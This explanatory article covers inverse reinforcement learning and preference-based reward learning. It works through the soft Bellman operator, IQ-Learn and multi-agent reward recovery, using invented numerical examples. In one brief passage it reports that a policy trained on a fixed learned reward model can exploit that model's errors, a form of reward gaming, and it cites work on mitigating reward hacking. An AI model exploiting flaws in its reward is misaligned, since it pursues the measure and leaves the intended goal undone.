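# Recovering Rewards from Preferences and Demonstrations with the Inverse Soft Bellman Operator, for One Agent and for Many

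## What does it mean to recover a reward from behaviour or preferences?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (such as a robot or a game-playing program) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number assigned to what the agent does in a given situation, and in the textbook case a programmer writes the rule that assigns it. The rule for chess is easy to write: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It is much harder to write a rule for most of what people want done. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is unclear what formula over the robot's sensor readings would express the goal.

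Recovering a reward means finding a reward function that would explain the evidence of what somebody wants. That evidence is either a record of how they act or their answers when asked which of two behaviours they prefer. Computer scientists call the version that starts from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning, and economists have long done much the same thing under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, lists some typical uses: a labour economist infers what workers value from the job offers they accept, and a health economist infers from treatment decisions how doctors trade risk against benefit. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, comes from Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward with 360 million parameters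 to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

### The decision problem

Nearly all of this work models decision-making as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probabilities P(s′|s,a) of landing in each next state s′, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent aims to maximise, on average, the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

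Two functions summarise the future. The value V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onwards. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the same quantity after the agent has taken action a first. The Bellman equation ties them together:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Suppose a cyclist riding home chooses between two routes at a junction and has no decisions to make after that. The main road starts easily (reward 3) and is then equally likely to be clear, with the rest of the ride worth 10, or jammed, with the rest worth 0. The canal path starts with a flight of steps (reward −0.5), but the rest of the ride is always pleasant and worth 10. With γ = 0.9, these invented numbers give a Q of 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5 for the main road and −0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.5 for the canal. The canal is the better choice even though its immediate reward r is lower, so someone who watches only the choice sees the effect of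 Q and not of r.

### Why the policy is soft

In the plain version of the problem, the best policy always takes the action with the highest Q. This makes it hard to infer a reward from behaviour. People in what looks like the same state choose differently, and a model that gives some of their choices zero probability cannot fit the data. The data are also less informative, because a cyclist following this policy would always take the canal, whether it was slightly or much better than the other routes.

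The usual remedy is to add a term to the objective that rewards randomness. In the entropy-regularised version, the agent receives a bonus at each step of β times the entropy of its policy, −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), where β is called the temperature. The entropy is largest when all actions are equally likely. The KL-regularised version instead subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and a reference policy μ, which measures how much the two distributions differ. When training uses a fixed dataset, μ is typically the behaviour policy that generated it, and the penalty keeps the learned policy near actions for which there is data.

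The form of the optimal policy follows in a few lines. Fix a state and look for the action probabilities q(a) that maximise

Σₐ q(a) Q(s,a) − β Σₐ q(a) log( q(a) / μ(a|s) ).

The objective is strictly concave, so it has a single maximum. Setting its derivative to zero, under the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, gives Q(s,a) − β log( q(a)/μ(a|s) ) = c, where c is the same for every action. Solving for q gives q(a) = μ(a|s) exp( (Q(s,a) − c)/β ), and the constraint then fixes c. Since every action contributes exactly c to the objective, the maximum is itself c, and that maximum is what V(s) means. Hence

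V(s) = β log Σₐ μ(a|s) exp( Q(s,a)/β )

π(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s))/β ).

V is a log-sum-exp of Q, and the policy is a softmax of Q, both weighted by μ. Dropping μ from both formulas gives the entropy version. A uniform μ gives the same policy as the entropy version but subtracts a constant from the reward at each step. V is now the soft value, and Q is the soft Q-function, which includes the entropy or KL term for all later steps but not for the action just taken.

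For the cyclist, with entropy and β = 1, the formulas give the canal path a probability of 73 per cent and a soft value of 8.81, which is the average Q of 8.23 plus an entropy bonus of 0.58. The canal's share rises above 99.99 per cent at β = 0.1 and falls to 52.5 per cent at β = 10. In the entropy version, V always lies between the highest Q and that Q plus β times the logarithm of the number of actions, which is why people call the log-sum-exp a smooth maximum.

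Rawat and Rust say that, from an economist's standpoint, it is unclear why a commuter would enjoy randomness for its own sake. Economists derive the same formulas by assuming that the person always takes the best option, but that each option also carries a private random shock that the observer cannot see, such as a cyclist's wish to ride by the canal today. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, the choice probabilities are exactly the softmax above. Kang proves that the two models are equivalent and points out that nobody could tell them apart from a record of states and actions. So the analyst can use the soft policy without taking a view on why behaviour looks noisy.

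### Demonstrations and comparisons

A demonstration is a record of states and actions from somebody doing the task, ideally well. The analyst assumes that the demonstrator follows the soft policy for some unknown reward, and looks for a reward that makes the recorded actions likely. In a comparison, a person looks at two short stretches of states and actions, called trajectory segments, and says which is better.

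*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats comparisons and demonstrations as the same act, a noisy choice of the option with the higher reward, but with different sets of options. In a comparison the options are an explicit pair, while in a demonstration they are implicitly all the trajectories the demonstrator could have produced. In the paper's example, a robot crosses a small grid with a rug on it. One comparison, in which a path around the rug is preferred to a path over it, rules out every reward on which walking over the rug is good, but it gives no information about the goal, since both paths end there. One demonstration rules out those rewards and also the ones on which reaching the goal is bad, because the demonstrator could have gone elsewhere. However, to learn from a demonstration the analyst has to guess what the demonstrator's options were, and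 a wrong guess distorts the inferred reward.

Demonstrations have other limits. People cannot demonstrate some tasks. Christiano and colleagues give the example of robots with many joints and a very non-human shape, whose behaviour a person can judge but not perform. The standard methods also assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider this assumption a serious limitation because the person being observed may still be learning the task.

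To turn comparisons into a reward one needs a rule that links the two, and the common choice is the Bradley–Terry model. Write R(σ) for the sum of r(s,a) over segment σ. Then the probability that the person prefers σ₁ to σ₂ is

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp R(σ₁) / ( exp R(σ₁) + exp R(σ₂) ).

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring σ₁ to σ₂ equal R(σ₁) − R(σ₂). If the first segment's rewards sum to 3 and the second's to 1, the model predicts that the person picks the first segment 88 per cent of the time. A difference of 4 gives 98 per cent, and a difference of zero gives 50. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the difference in points between two players predicting who wins.

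The model is a crude description of people. It sums rewards without discounting, so it assumes the judge doesn't care when in the clip the good things happen. It also implies that mistakes disappear as the gap between the sums grows. Real raters still make them, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random. A more basic objection comes from Knox and colleagues, whose result *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites. They found that differences in regret (how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour) predict people's labels on segments better than differences in summed reward. The model is still the default, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) adopts it as the standard framework.

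### Reward first, policy second

The usual way to use comparisons is to first train a neural network, the reward model, to predict the labels. The training loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the model's probability for the person's actual answer. In the 3-against-1 case above, the loss is 0.13 if the person picks the first segment and 2.13 if they pick the other. The second stage is to run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using the reward model in place of the missing reward.

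Christiano and colleagues showed that this works at scale. Their contractors compared clips of one to two seconds and typically took three to five seconds to answer, while the reward model and the policy kept training in parallel. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks they tried. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which no one had a reward formula. The two-stage split is also practical because the second stage can use any reinforcement learning algorithm that suits the task.

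Errors in the reward model carry over to the policy. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic, which estimates Q, and an actor, which is the policy. The critic learns from the reward model's outputs and the actor learns from the critic's. Q adds up rewards over a long future, so small errors accumulate. If the reward model is too high by 0.1 at every step and γ is 0.99, Q is too high by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Training then pushes the actor towards the actions with the highest estimated Q, including those whose Q the critic overestimates. Fresh comparisons of the agent's current behaviour can correct this, but a fixed dataset doesn't provide them. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons during training kept the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses.

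Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, count up to four separately trained networks in a typical system of this kind and attribute the high variance of its results to this chain of networks. They remove the reward model by rearranging the Bellman equation to compute a reward directly from the Q-function.

### Several agents, one reward

Many tasks involve a team, such as two people carrying a sofa downstairs, who each see their own end, decide where to step, and share one outcome. *O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) sets out the standard cooperative model. At each step, agent i receives a local observation oᵢ, which shows only part of the state, and picks an action aᵢ. In state s, the agents' joint action (a₁, …, aₙ) determines the probabilities of the next state and earns a single team reward r(s, a₁, …, aₙ). This model is called a decentralised partially observable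 Markov decision process. According to *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023), it differs from the general multi-agent game mainly in that all agents receive the same reward.

The formulas for V and π still hold with the joint action in place of the single action, but they become hard to use. The log-sum-exp now runs over every joint action, and ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion of them. The softmax policy also requires one decision-maker who sees everything and chooses for everyone, and none of the people on the stairs can do that.

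The common compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) calls the idea "quite vague" and traces it to planning research, where a central planner decided in advance what each agent would later do alone. Under a broad reading, training may use any information, including the other agents' policies and a joint estimate of value. After training, each agent acts on its own history of observations and actions. Preference data in this setting compare whole-team trajectories, so a label records which of two clips shows the team doing better, but not which agents were responsible.

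### Three aims

People who recover rewards want different things from them, and the aims differ a good deal in how much information they need.

Imitation is the least demanding goal. To copy a demonstrator in a familiar environment, one needs the probability of each action in each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that with enough data, the share of visits to a state in which the demonstrator took action a converges to π(a|s). Estimating these probabilities by counting does not require a reward. In large problems, where most states never recur, a reward can help as a compact summary of behaviour, but it need not be the demonstrator's actual reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features such as minutes in traffic and metres climbed. Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that a policy matching the demonstrator's expected discounted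 total of each feature earns the same expected discounted reward as the demonstrator, whatever the weights are, so the imitator does not have to learn the weights.

Finding a good policy requires more, because the agent may have to do better than anyone has shown it. It needs a reward, or something that does the same job, such as a Q-function. Either one only has to rank behaviours correctly in the environment at hand, so a recovered reward can be very useful without being the true one. On some tasks, the agents that Christiano and colleagues trained on human comparisons even outscored agents trained on the true reward. They suggest that people's answers produced a reward that was easier to learn from.

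Learning the true reward is the most demanding aim, and it matters when the environment is going to change. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so there was little past variation from which to estimate the effect of a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues, in work that Rawat and Rust describe, instead used car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed what they would do under other rates. For this purpose, a reward must do more than reproduce present behaviour, since many different rewards can do that.

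In the cyclist example, an observer who sees the rider choose the canal path 73 per cent of the time could explain it with the rewards given earlier, or with rewards of 8.5 for turning onto the canal path, 7.5 for turning onto the main road, and nothing for the rest of the ride. Both sets of rewards give the same Q-values, so both fit the records perfectly. But they lead to different predictions if the city retimes the traffic lights and the jams disappear. Under the original rewards, the main road's Q-value rises to 12 and the rider takes it 97 per cent of the time, whereas under the alternative rewards the rider still takes the canal path 73 per cent of the time. No number of records from before the change would help the observer choose between these predictions.

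## How does a Q-function determine a reward?

The cyclist's two sets of rewards give the same Q-values at the junction, but the rest of the ride is worth up to 10 under one set and nothing under the other. An observer who knew the Q-function at every point of the ride could therefore tell the two sets apart. A complete Q-function is consistent with only one reward, which we can find by rearranging the Bellman equation.

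### Rearranging the Bellman equation

In the entropy version, the soft Bellman equation is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = β log Σₐ exp( Q(s,a)/β ).

V depends only on Q, so anyone who knows Q and the transition probabilities knows everything in this equation except r. Solving for r gives the inverse soft Bellman operator, written T:

(TQ)(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)].

Recovering r from Q only requires looking one step ahead and subtracting, whereas going from r to Q means adding up rewards over the whole future, which usually takes many rounds of computation.

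Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and two actions: stay, which always keeps the agent in its current state, and move, which always takes it to the other. With γ = 0.5 and β = 1, the invented Q-values are 0 for staying at A, ln 3 (about 1.099) for moving from A, and 0 for both actions at B. The soft values are then V(A) = ln(1 + 3) ≈ 1.386 and V(B) = ln(1 + 1) ≈ 0.693. Together with the Q-values, they determine the rewards.

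| State and action | Q | Next state | γV(next state) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | A | 0.693 | −0.693 |
| A, move | 1.099 | B | 0.347 | 0.752 |
| B, stay | 0 | B | 0.347 | −0.347 |
| B, move | 0 | A | 0.693 | −0.693 |

The soft policy at A moves with probability exp(ln 3 − ln 4) = 3/4. At B it picks each action half the time. The reward for staying is 0.347 higher, but moving leads to A, whose discounted soft value is higher than B's by the same amount.

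### Which V?

Because the log-sum-exp assumes the best soft policy for Q, T as written above is the optimal version of the operator. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, a method for imitating demonstrations, begin with a version for a fixed policy π, which may be any policy at all. There V is the average Q-value under π plus the entropy bonus:

V^π(s) = E[ Q(s,a) − β log π(a|s) ], with a drawn from π.

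(They set β to 1.) If π_Q is the softmax policy for Q, then V^π(s) = V(s) − β KL(π‖π_Q) at each state, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is never negative, so the fixed-policy version never gives a lower reward than the optimal version, and the two rewards are equal when π = π_Q.

Hejna and Sadigh use a more general form without the entropy term, in which V^π(s) is just the average of Q(s,a) under π, though they keep the name "inverse soft-Bellman operator". One can also replace the log-sum-exp with a plain maximum, as *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how policies depend on rewards, does. Applied to the same invented Q-values, these choices give different rewards:

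| Definition of V | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | −0.693 | 0.752 | −0.347 | −0.693 |
| Uniform policy, with entropy | −0.621 | 0.752 | −0.347 | −0.621 |
| Uniform policy, no entropy | −0.275 | 1.099 | 0 | −0.275 |
| Maximum | −0.549 | 1.099 | 0 | −0.549 |

So a table of Q-values has no definite reward until someone specifies what the agent will do next and whether randomness earns a bonus.

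The choice depends partly on whether a program can list the actions. If it can, it can compute the log-sum-exp exactly. When actions are continuous, such as the torques on a robot's joints, the sum becomes an integral that is usually too hard to compute. Garg and colleagues therefore train a separate policy network to approximate π_Q and use it in the fixed-policy formula.

Hejna and Sadigh point out that in preference learning, an arbitrary π can be "extremely sub-optimal" even when the implicit reward agrees with the person's comparisons. The fixed-policy operator converts between Q and r correctly for any π, but it doesn't improve π. They therefore use the optimal operator where the learning algorithm can estimate it. Otherwise, they alternate between fitting Q and improving the policy, so that the fixed-policy operator approaches the optimal one.

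### Why the correspondence is one-to-one

The claim has two parts: different Q-functions give different rewards, and every reward comes from some Q-function. Mathematicians call such a map a bijection.

For a fixed policy, Garg and colleagues prove it with linear algebra. Let P^π be the matrix that averages a function over the next state and the next action, so that (P^π f)(s,a) = E[f(s′,a′)]. With a general β, the operator becomes

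T^π Q = (I − γP^π) Q + γβ P^π log π.

The last term does not involve Q, so everything depends on whether I − γP^π has an inverse. An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. Applying P^π therefore never increases the largest absolute value in f, and applying γP^π shrinks it to at most γ times what it was. Hence the series I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + … converges. Multiplying this series by I − γP^π cancels every term except I, so the series is the inverse, and each reward r has exactly one Q-function:

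Q = (I − γP^π)⁻¹ ( r − γβ P^π log π ).

The series is a discounted sum with one term for each future step. Hejna and Sadigh's proof is the same except that it omits the log π term. The argument also works with infinitely many states. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the invertibility result for bounded functions on general state spaces, and *SequenceMatch* (2023) adapts Garg and colleagues' proof to an infinite matrix for text generation.

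The optimal version needs a different proof, because the log-sum-exp is not linear in Q, so there is no fixed matrix to invert. For a fixed reward r, the proof uses an update that replaces Q(s,a) with r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]. A Q-function has r as its implicit reward exactly when this update leaves it unchanged. If two Q-functions differ by at most d everywhere, their soft values also differ by at most d, because adding d to every Q-value in a state adds exactly d to V, and raising a Q-value never lowers V. After one update, the two Q-functions differ by at most γd. The update is therefore a contraction, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem it leaves exactly one function unchanged.

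In the two-state example, every Q-value starts at zero and the update uses the four rewards from the first table. The largest error in Q falls from 1.099 to 0.347, then to 0.079 and 0.034. Each update at least halves this error because it is a contraction with factor γ = 0.5.

The same proof covers the version in *The Policy Cliff*, which uses a maximum, because a maximum also rises by d when every Q-value rises by d, and never falls when one Q-value rises. That paper chooses a Q-function first, then uses the inverse map to construct rewards for which that Q-function is optimal.

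Both proofs use γ < 1. With γ = 1, each reward function would correspond to infinitely many Q-functions. Adding a constant c to every Q-value adds c to every soft value, so each implicit reward rises by (1 − γ)c, which is zero when γ = 1. In the two-state example, where γ is 0.5, adding 1 to every Q-value adds 0.5 to every reward.

Other assumptions can replace discounting. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a finite text never returns to an earlier state. *From r to Q∗* (2024) uses this to prove the one-to-one result without discounting, by working backwards from the last token, after which there is no future reward. A process that runs forever has no last step to work backwards from. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) studies large populations of agents that maximise their long-run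 average reward, and adds a minorisation condition to make the soft Bellman update a contraction. In its usual form, such a condition requires that every state and action share some minimum probability of leading to the same next states.

### One recorded next state

The operator averages V over all possible next states, but a dataset usually records only the one that occurred. Garg and colleagues therefore compute a sampled reward, Q(s,a) − γV(s′), from each recorded transition. The average of this reward over next states equals (TQ)(s,a).

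The cyclist's main road has a Q-value of 7.5, so the sampled reward is 7.5 − 0.9 × 10 = −1.5 on a clear day and 7.5 − 0.9 × 0 = 7.5 on a jammed one. The average is 3, the correct reward.

The individual samples are harder to interpret. Garg and colleagues describe them as rewards for transitions, but that would give the cyclist a larger reward for running into a jam. This is because the formula subtracts the value of the next state, so a better next state leaves a smaller remainder. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that if the reward may depend on the next state, a Q-function determines only the reward's average over next states. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result for soft Q-functions. For example, the main road would have the same Q-value of 7.5 whether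 the reward was 3 on both kinds of day, or 6 on clear days and 0 on jammed ones.

The sampled form also biases a training loss that applies a curved function to it. Many methods penalise the square of the implicit reward to keep rewards from growing too large. For the main road the correct square is 3² = 9, but the squares of the two samples are 2.25 and 56.25, which average 29.25. The excess of 20.25 is γ² times the variance of V(s′), or 0.81 × 25. Part of the penalty therefore comes from the unpredictability of the traffic, and training can reduce it by making the values of clear and jammed roads more alike, whatever the true reward is.

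The logistic loss used for preference comparisons has the same problem. Suppose a person prefers the first stretch of the main road to the first stretch of the canal path, and the canal stretch has a reward of −0.5 with no randomness. The correct difference in reward is 3.5, so the Bradley–Terry model gives this preference a probability of 97 per cent, and the loss is 0.03. With single samples, the difference is −1 on clear days and 8 on jammed ones. The losses are 1.31 and 0.0003, which average 0.66, about 22 times the correct figure. Because the loss is convex, random variation in the difference can only raise the average loss. Collecting more transitions doesn't help if the loss still uses a single sample for each one.

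One remedy for the squared penalty is to draw two independent next states for the same state and action and multiply the two sampled rewards. For the main road, the four equally likely products are 2.25, −11.25, −11.25 and 56.25, which average 9. A simulator that can restart from any state can supply the second draw, but a record of human behaviour usually can't. Averaging V over many next states from a learned dynamics model before computing the loss reduces the bias in both cases, though the model introduces its own errors. When transitions are deterministic, as in the two-state example, a single sample is exact.

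### Earlier inverse operators

Garg and colleagues credit two earlier lines of work with similar operators. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, took the idea from control theory, where engineers sometimes choose a value function first and then work out the cost for which it is optimal. In their model the agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly. It pays a cost q(s) for being in a state, plus the KL divergence between its chosen probabilities and the passive dynamics p(s′|s), which describe what would happen without any control. Let v(s) be the expected total cost from state s onwards. For tasks that end on reaching a goal, their Bellman equation rearranges to

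q(s) = v(s) + log Σ p(s′|s) exp( −v(s′) ), with the sum over next states s′.

Written with rewards instead of costs, this is again a value minus a log-sum-exp of the values that follow. Dvijotham and Todorov estimated v from observed transitions, which is a convex optimisation problem, and then used the formula to compute q. They also estimated q directly, which gave the same result on a grid world but took about 20 times as long, because each optimisation step had to solve for the values again. This saving is still the main computational reason to learn values and compute the reward from them.

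In *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Piot, Geist and Pietquin introduced an "inverse optimal Bellman operator" and showed that it maps the solutions of imitation learning one-to-one onto those of inverse reinforcement learning.

### From data to a Q-function

All of this takes Q as given, but in practice a neural network estimates it from data. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) object in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* that IQ-Learn's estimated Q-function does not strictly satisfy the soft Bellman equation, so the reward computed from it may be inaccurate. Taken literally, the objection cannot apply to the exact optimal operator, since every Q-function satisfies the equation for its own implicit reward, but it does apply to the approximations. If the policy network lags behind Q, V^π is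 too low and the rewards come out too high. The log-sum-exp also includes actions absent from the data, whose Q-values may be little more than guesses.

Small relative errors in Q can also cause large errors in the reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 at every step and γ is 0.99. Ignoring entropy, Q is then about 100, so a 1 per cent error in a single Q-value shifts the corresponding reward by about 1, as much as the reward itself.

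Even perfect estimation from unlimited demonstrations would not determine the reward, because demonstrations reveal only the policy, which depends only on the differences between Q-values within each state. Adding 10 to both Q-values at A, for example, leaves the probability of moving at 3/4 but changes the implicit reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) gives a Q-function that fits any demonstrator who takes every action with positive probability. With β = 1, this function is Q(s,a) = log π(a|s). The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so every soft value is log 1 = 0, and the implicit reward is also log π(a|s). This reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly, even though it gives future states no value. Dvijotham and Todorov could recover a unique cost from behaviour because their model fixes the control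 cost in advance, leaving only a cost for each state to find. In an ordinary Markov decision process, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward, but many such pairs can fit the same data.

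## How are rewards recovered from demonstrations?

Many rewards explain the same demonstrations, so a method that returns only one needs a rule for choosing it. Many methods take this rule from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features and looked for the most random policy whose expected discounted total of each feature matches the demonstrator's. The feature weights are the Lagrange multipliers of the matching constraints. Zeng and colleagues proved that the same weights also maximise the likelihood of the recorded actions.

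Ho and Ermon generalised the problem in 2016 to rewards of any form. Let ρ_π(s,a) be the occupancy measure of a policy π, meaning the discounted share of its time that it spends taking action a in state s, and let ρ_E be the same for the demonstrator, usually called the expert. H(π) is the policy's average entropy under ρ_π. The problem is then

max over r, min over π: E_ρE[r(s,a)] − E_ρπ[r(s,a)] − βH(π) − ψ(r).

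For a given reward, the minimisation finds the policy that earns the most reward plus entropy, which is ordinary entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. The maximisation finds the reward under which the expert does best compared with that learned policy. The last term, the regulariser ψ, is a convex penalty. Without it, the reward for an action that the expert takes more often than the learned policy does could grow without limit.

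Solving this directly is slow, because every change to the reward requires solving a new reinforcement learning problem. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, instead trains a policy against a classifier that learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's. This adversarial training is faster but often unstable.

### From two searches to one

IQ-Learn (Garg et al.) removes the min-max optimization between reward and policy by searching over Q-functions. For a fixed policy π, each reward r corresponds to exactly one Q-function, so T^πQ, where T^π is the inverse soft Bellman operator, can replace r throughout the problem.

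The terms that involve the rival policy then simplify. Its average implicit reward plus its entropy bonus equals the average of V^π(s) − γV^π(s′) over its own steps. In the discounted sum, the −γV^π(s₁) from the first step cancels the +γV^π(s₁) from the second, and so on down the trajectory, until only the starting state is left:

E_ρπ[T^πQ] + βH(π) = (1 − γ) E[V^π(s₀)].

Garg and colleagues choose regularisers of the form ψ(r) = E_ρE[r − φ(r)], where φ is a concave function. The whole objective becomes

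J(π,Q) = E_ρE[ φ( Q(s,a) − γE[V^π(s′)] ) ] − (1 − γ) E[V^π(s₀)].

The policy now appears only inside V^π, which has a minus sign both times. If φ never decreases, the minimising policy is therefore the one that makes V^π as large as possible in every state. That is the softmax policy for Q, and its value is the log-sum-exp V. The inner problem has a closed-form solution, which leaves a single function to maximise:

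J*(Q) = E_ρE[ φ( Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)] ) ] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)].

This function is concave. V is convex in Q, so the implicit reward is concave in Q, and applying a non-decreasing concave φ preserves that concavity. Gradient ascent on a table of Q-values therefore cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. This guarantee no longer holds when a neural network represents Q, because the objective is generally not concave in the network's weights.

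### What the χ² regulariser does

Garg and colleagues mostly use φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), where a smaller α means a heavier penalty. The objective is then

max over Q: E_ρE[ Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)] ] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] − (1/4α) E_ρE[ ( Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)] )² ].

The first term raises the implicit reward on the expert's steps. The second subtracts what the best soft policy could earn from the start, so raising every Q-value by the same amount does not improve the objective. The third penalises large implicit rewards on the expert's steps. This φ increases only up to x = 2α, so the argument above does not cover every Q-function. Garg and colleagues prove that the solution is still unique and lies where φ is increasing.

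The cancellation along trajectories also applies to the expert's steps, turning the first two terms into E_ρE[Q(s,a) − V(s)], which is β times the average log-probability that the softmax policy gives to the expert's actions. As Kang points out, these two terms only fit the policy to the expert's choices, and adding any function of the state to Q leaves them unchanged. The penalty therefore determines which of the equally well-fitting rewards is chosen. When α is large, the method in effect reproduces the expert's policy and then picks the compatible reward with the smallest mean square on the expert's steps, though nothing about the expert's task implies that this is the true reward.

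The penalty also affects the policy. For a fixed π, the best reward is 2α(1 − ρ_π/ρ_E), which is positive where the expert takes an action more often than the policy does and negative where the expert takes it less often. The cyclist with the alternative rewards (8.5 for the canal, 7.5 for the main road and nothing afterwards) chooses the canal 73 per cent of the time at β = 1. Solving the equations with α = 5 (a calculation not in the paper) gives a policy that takes the canal 71 per cent of the time and a reward gap between the routes of 0.91 instead of 1. With α = 0.5, the figures are 63 per cent and 0.52. Without the entropy bonus, exact imitation would be optimal and the formula would give a reward of zero everywhere.

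Other choices of φ minimise other distances between the two occupancy measures and return other rewards. Here w stands for ρ_π/ρ_E.

| Restriction or φ | Distance minimised | Reward returned |
|---|---|---|
| Reward between −½ and ½ | Total variation | ½ if w < 1, −½ if w > 1 |
| Reward changes smoothly | Wasserstein-1 | No closed form |
| φ(x) = x − x²/(4α) | χ² | 2α(1 − w) |
| φ(x) = log(2 − e^(−x)) | Jensen–Shannon | log( (1 + 1/w)/2 ) |
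| φ(x) = −e^(−(x+1)) | Reverse KL | −(1 + log w) |

Garg and colleagues compared several of these on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, using one demonstration and ten random seeds. The χ², Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger (another distance in this family) versions scored about the same, and the KL version did worse. Quite different reward formulas can therefore produce similarly good imitation, so a good imitation score is weak evidence that the reward is right.

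### Training and reading off the reward

When a program can list the actions, each training step moves Q up the gradient of J*. With continuous actions, a policy network π approximates the softmax policy, and the algorithm alternates between updating Q and updating π. It changes Q to increase J(π,Q) while holding π fixed, then holds Q fixed and moves π towards the softmax policy using the update from soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Garg and colleagues say the change to existing code takes fewer than 15 lines.

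A network trained directly on the term for the starting states overfits the values of those few states. Garg and colleagues therefore replace the term with the average of V(s) − γV(s′) over recorded steps, which has the same expected value as the original term for data from any policy with the same starting states. Their online version draws half of these steps from the expert and half from the agent's own experience, while the offline version uses only the expert's steps.

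A small example shows why the agent's own experience helps. In a three-state loop, one action leads half the time to a state that the single demonstration never visited. Behavioural cloning, which just copies the expert's action probabilities, had no data on what to do there and scored 54 out of 100. Online IQ-Learn scored 100 because the agent's own experience showed which action leads back to the states in the demonstration.

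After training, the algorithm computes the sampled reward as Q(s,a) − γV(s′), where the next state s′ comes from the environment or a model of it.

### The 2021 experiments

Garg and colleagues tested each method on MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robot control, using one demonstration and allowing it to interact with the environment. The table below includes ValueDICE, an earlier method that also learns a Q-function but trains its policy adversarially.

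| Task | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3253 | 3312 | 3546 | 3533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3080 | 3836 | 5077 | 5098 |
| Walker | 4014 | 3843 | 5134 | 5275 |
| Ant | 2299 | 1806 | 4363 | 4700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 645 | 5227 | 5313 |

The Humanoid result stands out because the earlier methods barely worked on that task. On Atari games, with 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn scored 19 against the expert's 21 on Pong, 807 against 823 on Space Invaders, and 3,025 against 4,295 on BeamRider. It beat the expert on Q*bert, 12,940 to 11,496.

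The experts in these tests were trained programs, not people. Garg and colleagues trained the MuJoCo experts with soft actor-critic, so these experts were close to the soft policies the method assumes. People may fit that assumption much less well.

Garg and colleagues tested the recovered reward itself by computing its correlation with the true reward. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forwards, the correlation over whole episodes was 0.99 after training on 10 demonstrations. It was also 0.99 on CartPole, but lower on LunarLander (0.92), Half-Cheetah (0.86) and Pong (0.67).

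The Hopper correlation shows that the implicit reward separated good episodes from bad ones in the environment where it was learned, which is useful for comparing policies there. But whole-episode totals can agree even when the rewards for single steps do not, because errors can cancel over an episode. Totals also depend heavily on how long an episode lasts. CartPole gives a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stays up, so a constant positive reward would have a correlation of exactly 1 with the true total while containing no information about which actions help. Hopper also gives a bonus for each step until the robot falls, so a high correlation is fairly easy to get there. GAIL reached 0.90 on Hopper, and SQIL, which simply assigns 1 to the expert's steps and 0 to the agent's, reached 0.72.

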